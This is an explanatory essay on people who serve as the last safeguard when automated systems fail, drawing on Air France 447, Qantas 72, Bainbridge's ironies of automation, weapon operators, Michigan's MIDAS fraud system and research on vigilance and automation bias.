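# People as fallback safeguards in autonomous systems

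## What it means to rely on a person when automation fails

Many automated systems keep a person as the last safeguard. This person, the human fallback, takes over or stops the machine if it fails, and may have other duties too. Examples include the driver of a car that steers itself, the pilot who watches an autopilot and the operator who can stop a weapon before it strikes. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law puts people into automated decisions, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the resilience role, one of nine they identify. The person in this role limits the harm when the system malfunctions or breaks down.

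### Air France flight 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, later reconstructed the flight from its recorders. About three hours and forty minutes after take-off, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. At 2:10:05 Universal Time the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers were receiving conflicting speeds. The control system was "reacting as designed", in the words of the Flight Safety Foundation, when it rejected the data, switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and fell back to control rules that give pilots less protection against leaving the safe range of speed and attitude.

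The copilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls" and began to fly. He made large, fast roll inputs and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. Less than a minute after the disconnection, it had left its flight envelope, the range in which it can fly under control. It was stalling; the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back after about a minute and a half, but the crew never understood what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28 and nobody survived. According to the BEA, the original fault, an incorrect speed reading, lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right.

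*The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of automation as machinery that senses its surroundings, processes the data and decides, and then either acts on the world or informs a person. The autopilot of flight 447 sensed, decided and acted. Autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on how much of this a system can do without a person, for how long and in what range of conditions. An autopilot that holds its course over an ocean for hours has a good deal of autonomy, but only while it has reliable airspeed readings.

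People who write about automation call the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a loop, and describe a person's role by their position relative to it. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human off the loop, nobody approves the system's actions or watches it. The two copilots were on the loop until the autopilot disconnected, and a moment later they were doing the sensing, deciding and acting themselves. Because the autopilot had disconnected, they did not have to override it, which would have meant replacing its action with their own while it was still working. A disconnection comes with an alarm, but before overriding a machine, a person must conclude that it is wrong.

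A car can often stop off the road, and many industrial plants can shut down. Both are then in a safe state, meaning that they can be left alone without further danger. A system is fail-safe if it stops safely when something in it breaks, and fail-operational if it keeps working. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that a machine should shut down automatically where shut-down is simple and cheap, but that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, need stabilising instead. An airliner at 35,000 feet cannot reach a safe state until it lands. The autopilot of flight 447 could not carry on without airspeed data, so the aircraft as a whole was fail-operational only if the pilots kept it flying.

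For a person to work as a fallback, they must notice the failure, take over in time, and have the skill, authority and controls to do what the situation requires. If any of these conditions is not met, the safeguard fails. Several of these conditions were met on flight 447. The copilot took the controls at once, and eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said that they had lost the speeds. Nobody disputed their authority to fly. The BEA found that the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded and that the engines always responded.

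The copilots had noticed the first failure but not the second, the stall. No message on their screens clearly indicated that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. The stall warning was misleading because the system discarded its angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without them the warning stopped. So it went quiet when the aircraft was deep in the stall and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. Neither copilot had high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

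The BEA thought the problem went beyond this crew. It said aviation's "safety model" always assumes that pilots will first steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault, so that they can find the right procedure. On flight 447, the failure to steady the aircraft also made the diagnosis impossible. The steps are therefore connected, and trouble with one can use up the attention a person needs for the next.

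More recent work on artificial intelligence sets similar conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that overseers can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. It warns against giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". It also ranks handover, where a person takes over from a failed system, as the least demanding of three ways oversight can succeed. Flight 447 suggests that handover is harder than this ranking implies, at least when the person has only a minute to act. Legal responsibility for the crash is still disputed. A Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in May 2026, after an acquittal in 2023, and both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

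### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge explained why a person who has to take over when automation fails is likely to be badly prepared to do so. Her paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect.

A designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate as much as possible. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the system is running. And the operator must still do whatever nobody could work out how to automate. This can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" to which the designer may have given little thought.

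The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner. He will also struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Operators take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they ought then to be more skilled than average and less busy.

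Knowledge also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

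Watching is hardly easier, because vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. A deeper difficulty is that the operator has to judge whether the automation is working properly, even though it is there because it does the job better than the operator. If a computer uses more factors than a person can and works faster, nobody can check its steps as it goes. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most judge broadly whether its decisions seemed acceptable.

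Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" recommends that operators control the system by hand for part of every shift or, if that is impractical, practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and written procedures can't cover one. Employers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't apply. The systems that need human intervention least often may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

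Bainbridge argued from other people's experiments and from things she had heard about, such as a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep the operators from switching to manual. She did not test the argument as a whole, but Flight 447 fits it well. The copilot in the left-hand seat had 4,479 hours on the aircraft type, but in the previous six months he had flown 204 hours and made nine landings. An internal Air France review in 2006 had already called the piloting abilities of some long-haul pilots weak.

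Still, flight 447 is only one accident, and other crews handled the same fault safely. Air France pilots had reported six losses of airspeed readings in cruise by November 2008, and in the incidents that the airline later summarised for the BEA, the nose stayed between 3 degrees down and 7 degrees up. On flight 447 it reached 11 degrees up within ten seconds. Losing practice at manual flying seems to make a bad takeover more likely, but not certain.

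### Why designers still choose people

Bainbridge mentions that people are sometimes kept in automated systems because automating certain modes of operation may cost more than the product is worth, or because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. Legislators, courts and agencies have also put people into automated processes, or taken them out, to protect some value. Jones examined five such cases and found that the move backfired.

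A better reason is that people can respond to situations the designer did not foresee. In October 2008, eight months before flight 447, another A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* reports that one of the three units supplying air data to the aircraft's computers began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, mostly spurious warnings appeared, and two minutes after the first false values the aircraft suddenly pitched nose-down. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011), the Australian investigators knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which the design limitation behind this dive had produced a pitch-down command, and they never established what had set off the false data.

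The computer then rejected the approach to Learmonth airfield that the first officer tried to enter, so the captain devised his own, as AIN (2017) describes. He circled down until he was alongside the airfield at 11,000 feet, set the thrust to idle, and calculated that he had 8,000 feet to lose before a ten-mile final approach. He flew it by eye, worried throughout that the nose would drop again, and landed.

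Resilience engineering, a school of safety research, holds that such improvising also keeps most systems running on ordinary days. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, complain that their field has treated the variability of human performance as a liability that training, procedures, design and automation should remove. They regard it as "an indispensable asset" because work-as-imagined, the job as designers and managers picture it, differs from work-as-done, the job as people actually do it. No designer knows the conditions of use exactly, so this difference never disappears, and people make up for it by adapting.

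A 1996 study by Cook and Woods describes anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, the staff went through an elaborate routine of plugging, labelling and rearranging so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. Accident statistics do not record this kind of work because nothing went wrong.

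Hollnagel and Dekker also make a formal argument about the machine's limits, treating its program as a finite automaton. One fixed rule gives the next state, λ(s, i), from the current state s and an input i, and another gives the output, δ(s, i). If the person supplies an input for which the designer defined no rule, the machine does nothing or moves to a default state. If the machine misinterprets the input, it may end up in a state that nobody anticipated. The person must therefore choose from options that the designer defined in advance. The approach that the Qantas computer would not accept looks like an example of this restriction, which the captain got round by working outside those options.

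Variability can also cause deaths, and the copilot who pulled the nose up on flight 447 was improvising too. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed. That could be seen as sensible adaptation, since those flights landed, or as a warning that everyone missed. Hollnagel and Dekker do not defend every adaptation. They want organisations to keep variability within acceptable limits by learning how people really work, rather than by insisting on compliance. Their paper helps correct the habit of seeing only human error, but it gives no figures on how often adaptation rescues or wrecks a system, so it is a poor guide to how far anyone should count on the rescue.

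People need a chance to prepare if they are to adapt when automation fails. Pilots did not have that chance when the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, because nobody had told them about software that could push the nose down. That software later did so in two fatal crashes.

Adaptation also requires time. Bainbridge concluded that people "can be impressive problem solvers" when they are not hurried, but are less effective under time pressure. The Qantas captain had daylight, two working data units and room to circle, while the Air France copilots were in cloud at night, with less than a minute before the aircraft left its flight envelope. Bainbridge's advice to designers also depended on the time available. Manual shut-down is adequate if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If there is less time, a few heavily practised responses may provide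 more. If the failure unfolds in seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever the expense. If an automatic response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

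## The different roles given to people

Some people who work alongside an automated system are there for reasons other than taking over when it fails. An official may be there to catch mistakes in individual decisions, and a driver may be there because somebody wanted to protect the driver's job. Crootof and colleagues give nine reasons why lawmakers and regulators might want a person involved in an automated decision.

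| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit a result to unusual circumstances or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk score that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them |
| Resilience | Limit harm when the system malfunctions or breaks down | A pilot takes over from a failing autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the people affected can accept or contest | A manager explains a dismissal that software recommended |
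| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person and not as data | A judge passes sentence, even if software could predict reoffending better |
| Accountability | Answer legally or morally for the outcome | A doctor takes responsibility for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | An official signs off every result, whether or not this changes anything |
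| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A trucker stays in the cab of a truck that can drive itself |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software |

Crootof and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and one person often has several roles at once. Only the corrective and resilience roles are mainly meant to make the system work better or more safely. A person can fill some of the others without being useful in an emergency, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in automated systems today are stand-ins.

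The public may also want a person involved for reasons other than safety. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision.

### Taking over and stopping

When a system fails, a human fallback can either take over its work or stop it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has to take over flying after the autopilot sends the aircraft into a nosedive. Their example of stopping a system is the cartoon character Homer Simpson using a manual override to prevent a meltdown at the nuclear power plant where he works.

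Someone who takes over from a machine must be able to do its job, as the Qantas captain did when he flew his approach by eye. To stop a process, a plant operator only has to recognise that something is wrong and have an emergency button that works, and may not know how to run the process by hand. Stopping helps only if the system has a safe state to go to.

A person who stops a system may still have to take over part of its work. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for an American defence think tank, notes that a system may not be safe as soon as a person takes control, because the person may first have to bring it to safety. A nuclear reactor can shut itself down by dropping control rods into its core, but Scharre cites Three Mile Island and Fukushima as evidence that this is not always enough. At Three Mile Island, the staff still had to manage the plant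 after the reactor had shut down, and they uncovered the core, partly because their instruments showed an open valve as closed.

Stopping is also easier to hand to a machine. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. People supervised the markets in principle, but the trades were too fast for them. American regulators responded partly with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices drop too quickly. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Somebody has to set a circuit breaker's threshold in advance, so it doesn't replace a person who can recognise an unforeseen failure. Scharre adds that war has no regulator who can halt both sides, so armed forces have to build their own safeguards.

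### Telling a fallback from a corrector

The resilience role is easily confused with the corrective role because both involve overruling a machine. It helps to ask what prompts the person to act, how often they act, and what power they need.

Correctors routinely check the system's outputs while it is otherwise working, and they need the power to change individual outputs. Fallbacks respond when the system fails, which may not happen for years. They then need control over the whole system, either to run it or to shut it down.

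Errors by the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS) often went uncorrected. Michigan's unemployment agency used it to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MIDAS flagged a claimant and sent out a questionnaire, frequently to a mailbox nobody was checking. If no reply came, it charged the claimant with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. In many cases, no official looked at the finding at any stage.

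Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that its computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency was reviewing its own work. In most of the reversed cases, people had still received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. Crootof and colleagues report a wider gap, with 93 per cent of the automated findings wrong compared with 44 per cent of those that a person had reviewed. But the 93 per cent comes from a separate, early state review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

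The findings that went to an investigator held up better, though this may be partly because those cases differed from the rest. Their error rate of 44 per cent was still very high. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain it. In 72 per cent of the reversed cases that had involved staff, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. This could make someone who had earned money in only some weeks appear to have worked in weeks for which they had claimed benefits. An investigator who accepted this practice would have repeated the computer's mistake.

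By all three tests, the investigators were correctors. They responded to individual findings, acted routinely, and needed the power to change each finding. If the agency's explanation is right, MIDAS had not broken down, since much of the trouble came from a rule that people had chosen. An investigator could clear one claimant, but the averaging would keep producing false findings about others. To prevent that, someone had to review the findings as a whole and have the authority to switch off the automatic decisions. The agency switched them off in August 2015, nearly two years after the first of the cases it later reviewed.

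The agency later settled a lawsuit over the system. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement, which confirmed that trained staff would review every potential fraud case. It also covered wage records, which employers would now supply in a form that let the agency assign wages to particular weeks. The better records may well matter as much as the extra reviewers.

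The three questions have the opposite answers for a pilot who monitors an autopilot. The pilot steps in only when something fails, which is rare, and then has to take full control of the aircraft. Scharre describes airline pilots as largely having this role, because automation now does the essential work of flying.

A weapon operator who approves each target is harder to classify. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, an article about how soldiers should work with autonomous systems, describes a weapon that can engage and destroy targets without supervision. Military doctrine still requires a person to authorise particular targets, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. By the three tests, this person is a corrector. Each proposed target requires their decision, so they act often, and they need the power to refuse.

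An operator who refuses to approve a shot can contain a malfunction, for example when a faulty weapon has mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. But the weapon remains faulty and may pick another wrong target a minute later, which the operator must also catch. Requiring approval also gives no protection if the fault causes the weapon to fire without it. To act as a fallback, the operator must be able to recognize a pattern of errors and take the weapon out of service.

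### Two lists from the weapons literature

Scharre divides the work of a weapon's operator into three roles. An essential operator is a person the weapon needs to complete an attack accurately and effectively. A moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the harm it may do to civilians. A fail-safe can alter or halt the weapon's operation if the weapon starts to fail, or if circumstances change so that the attack is no longer appropriate.

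One officer had all three roles during the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. An officer in the aircraft steered their weapon remotely, using the picture from its infrared sensor. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

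The officer was an essential operator because the weapon needed steering, a moral agent because he judged that the target was not worth the likely damage, and a fail-safe because he called off the attack. But the weapon had worked properly. The crew had launched it on coordinates from their operations centre, and the place was not what they had expected. In Crootof and colleagues' terms, this was a situational correction, so Scharre's fail-safe role covers some correction as well as resilience.

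Automation can separate these roles. Nobody needs to steer a satellite-guided bomb after its release, so the crew are no longer essential operators. They can still be moral agents and fail-safes if they can see the target area shortly before impact and abort the attack. Scharre finds a similar split in hospitals, where a life-support machine does the essential work while people decide whether to continue treatment.

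Supporters of meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep real control over the use of force, give people a different set of roles. A fail-safe actor prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or causing them excessive harm. An accountability attractor ensures that a court can hold somebody criminally responsible if the weapon's actions break international law. A moral agency enactor ensures that people, not machines, make decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of those caught up in war.

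Scharre starts from what operators currently do, whereas this list starts from what law and ethics require of them. This list therefore leaves out the essential operator, since a weapon doesn't violate anyone's rights merely by steering itself. It also adds accountability, which Scharre's omits. The moral roles also differ. Scharre's moral agent weighs military necessity against harm, and can do it well or badly. The moral agency enactor is closer to the dignitary role, where the main concern is that a person makes the decision at all.

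Both lists include a fail-safe, but Scharre's definition is wider because it also covers attacks that have become inappropriate for reasons other than a malfunction. An operator might meet his definition mostly by cancelling attacks when civilians appear, which is valuable but doesn't show that they would recognise a fault in the weapon's software.

### When one person holds several roles

The Kosovo officer's three roles supported one another, because he was already watching the picture and steering the weapon and so was well placed to abort. Combining roles often works less well.

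Frequent approvals can use up the attention a person needs to act as a fallback. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms through the security check at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where AI scanners flagged spectators and staff then searched them by hand. Early accounts blamed human error. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the staff may have been tired from searching so many people quickly before the match, and may have lost faith in a scanner that was nearly always wrong. This is only a possible explanation of one incident, but the same could easily happen to a weapon operator. Someone who has approved hundreds of sensible targets may be too busy, or too used to agreeing, to notice when the weapon starts behaving strangely.

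On the other hand, a person with nothing to approve may lose both attention and skill, as Bainbridge warned, so removing routine work from the person serving as the fallback is not clearly an improvement. The value of that work depends on whether it keeps the person aware of how the system is behaving, and a long series of yes-or-no questions may not do that.

The friction and resilience roles can also conflict. Human slowness helps a regulator who wants to slow down high-speed trading, but it can be fatal in an aircraft that is losing speed.

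The conflict between accountability and resilience is more serious. Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A person acting as a fallback needs much the same things, but an organisation that mainly wants somebody to blame can use someone who lacks them. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented a "moral crumple zone". Crootof and colleagues give the milder example of a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who takes complaints but can only reply that the computer won't allow anything else.

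People who want to keep their jobs have a reason to describe themselves as safeguards. They may be right, and Crootof and colleagues accept that protecting jobs and correcting errors often go together at present. But if a truck driver is really there to preserve a job, the claim that the driver prevents accidents can distract from other ways of preventing them, such as better software. Keeping the driver could even lead to more accidents. Being clear about the driver's purpose would therefore help everyone.

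### A formal classification

Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how much a person can influence the machine's result. They use the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory, which studies what kinds of problem a computer can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause at certain points, write a question w on a special tape and receive an answer f(w) from outside. In their model the person provides the answers, so f stands for the person's judgment.

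A question counts as a "real query" only if the program can follow more than one path after it and these paths can lead to different outputs. Asking a person what one plus one is and ignoring the reply would not count. The person may also write an emergency-stop symbol, which ends the computation with no output, but this does not count as a different output.

The number of real queries determines the type of arrangement, and Chiodo and colleagues use route-planning software to illustrate each one:

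- In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. The program calculates one route, and the driver can only accept it or ignore it. Mathematically, the program computes a total function, meaning that it gives an output for every input without needing anything from the person.
- In an endpoint action, there is exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the final output. The program offers several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
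- In an involved interaction, there is more than one real query, and possibly no limit on the number. The program asks when the driver is travelling and what they need to bring, and might end up recommending the train. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

These types don't match the usual vocabulary well. An operator who can only approve or block each target is a human in the loop, because the weapon can't attack without approval. On the formal definition, this is trivial monitoring, since the operator can stop an attack but can't choose another one. The Kosovo officer, who steered throughout the weapon's flight, looks more like involved interaction. "Trivial" describes the person's effect on the calculation, not the importance of the job. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can only stop a machine may have a crucial safety role.

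A person in trivial monitoring can prevent a bad result but can't improve it, and may be too tired, too trusting or too timid to object. An endpoint action gives the person a real choice, but the outcome depends on what they know at that moment. Chiodo and colleagues use the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 as an example. The cathedral's detection system sent an employee on his third day in the job a short message that didn't give the fire's exact location. He sent a guard to check the attic, a six-minute climb, but the guard went up into the neighbouring building by mistake. The employee then tried to reach his manager instead of the fire brigade. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

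Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. The person can influence the result at many points and has more chances to spot a problem before it does any harm. But they also argue that this kind of interaction makes the outcome harder to predict and makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the person or the machine caused a failure, a trade-off they describe as unavoidable. More interaction can also tire people out, and many exchanges may hide that the person has little effect.

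Chiodo and colleagues base their argument on definitions and case studies, with no experiment comparing the three arrangements. They acknowledge that their definitions leave out human limits. In their model, asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to offering them a single list of 2^20 (more than a million) options, although a person could manage only the questions.

The model fits a human fallback who stops the system better than one who takes it over. The emergency symbol ends the process with no output, which suits a plant that can shut down but not an aircraft in flight. Chiodo and colleagues classify an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as trivial monitoring, even though its driver could brake and take the wheel. A driver who does that chooses what the car does next, which their definition doesn't seem to allow. The model also assumes that the oracle answers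 instantly, so it represents an operator who has half an hour to respond the same way as one who has half a second.

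## Noticing that the system has failed

In Chiodo and colleagues' model, the program always stops and prompts the person with a question. Real systems often fail without prompting anyone, so a human fallback must first notice that something is wrong.

Some failures trigger an alert, as when the autopilot disconnected on flight 447. In other cases, the system keeps running without an alarm, and the person has to discover the fault alone. Michigan's fraud software failed this way. Someone supervising a self-driving car may also have to spot a hazard that the software has misjudged, as in Tempe, Arizona, where the Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

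A failure that triggers no alarm is harder for people to handle than one that does, because they need a reason to look for trouble while everything seems normal. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission when a person follows wrong guidance from the machine. People can also mishandle failures that trigger alarms, because they may misread the alarm or have learned to ignore it.

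### Losing attention

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British air force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He later built a laboratory version of the job. In sessions that could last two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported its rare double steps.

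The volunteers missed more double steps as time went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of research, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

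Detection can decline in much less than half an hour. In a newer test, people watch a stream of images, most shown for 800 milliseconds, and respond when one stays on the screen for 1,120 milliseconds. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) reports that their detection rate falls within three minutes.

A falling detection rate can have different causes, and Skinner and Giesbrecht use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, to separate two of them. Suppose that at each moment the observer has some amount of evidence that a target is present. The amount varies at random but is higher on average when there really is a target. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which the observer decides to report a target. If both kinds of evidence follow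 bell curves of the same width, and c counts from the midpoint between the averages, then:

- hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An observer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 detects 84 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of occasions without a target. If the observer becomes worse at telling targets from non-targets, so that d′ falls to 1, hits drop to 69 per cent and false alarms rise to 31 per cent. If d′ stays at 2 but the observer grows more reluctant to report, so that c rises to 0.5, hits also drop to 69 per cent, but false alarms fall to 7 per cent.

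A clearer display may help an operator who can't tell a fault from normal operation, but it will do less for one who noticed something odd and decided not to mention it.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which cause is more important, falling sensitivity or growing reluctance to report a target. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity declined during the watch in the vast majority of 138 conditions from 42 studies. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in many modern experiments raise hardly any false alarms even at the start. Their false-alarm rate has no room to fall, so growing reluctance appears only as missed targets and looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen, but they think dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity goes too far.

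They also discuss the possibility that the observer may have stopped attending to the display, a cause that the equations leave out. When researchers reanalysed one large recent set of results, they no longer found a loss of sensitivity but did find evidence of lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. This may be the most dangerous possibility for a human fallback, because a driver who is looking elsewhere will miss an obvious hazard as easily as a subtle one.

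### Missing what rarely happens

Faults in reliable machines are rare, and people tend to miss rare things even when they are not tired. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds. The target was a disc slightly larger than the others, and it appeared in between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows, depending on the participant. When targets were rarer, people found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they were more reluctant to report a target. Skinner and Giesbrecht cite later work, including some by Wolfe and colleagues, that shifted people's criterion for reporting a target by changing the instructions, the rewards or how common the targets were.

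Some of this reluctance is reasonable. If a proportion p of events are targets, someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should report a target when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely with a target as without one. That ratio is about 1.8 when p is 36 per cent, and 49 when p is 2 per cent. But if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio at 2 per cent drops to about 0.5. A pilot or plant operator should therefore speak up on quite weak evidence.

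People may miss a system's failure because they seem to adjust how often they report the events they are watching for to how often those events occur. They start a session expecting too many and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation. If it is right, part of what looks like tiredness on a long watch is learning, and a rested operator who has learned that faults are rare would still be slow to report one.

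Real faults, such as the one on Qantas flight 72, can be far rarer than any target in a laboratory experiment. No experiment can measure how often people would miss a fault that rare.

### Trusting a reliable machine

A machine that nearly always works gives people little reason to check it. They may develop automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

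An operator who has found nothing wrong for months has less reason to keep checking than one who occasionally catches a mistake. That operator will probably check less, and may not start checking more again when a worn sensor or a software update makes the machine less reliable. Organisations can also make trusting the machine part of their routines. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions the Patriot missile batteries involved in fatal accidents in 2003, whose crews had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

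Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people accept a machine's advice about a military target. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

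In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. The differences are modest, however, and because changing an answer was often right, the figures measure how often people deferred to the AI rather than how often it misled them.

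Kahn and colleagues counted the errors in 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier rounds, which people could answer correctly by looking carefully. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent, but the trial totals include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the risk of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

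Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people became more familiar with AI in that time.

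The rate at which both groups seemed to reject correct advice, about 45 per cent of trials, is doubtful. It probably includes many trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, who had no reason to change anything. The comparison covers 1,592 trials by members of the public, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45, or about 1,580). If the rate were accurate, needless distrust would be a much bigger problem than automation bias.

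People gave way to a robot far more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played drone operators and saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had shown. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, then they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

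| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

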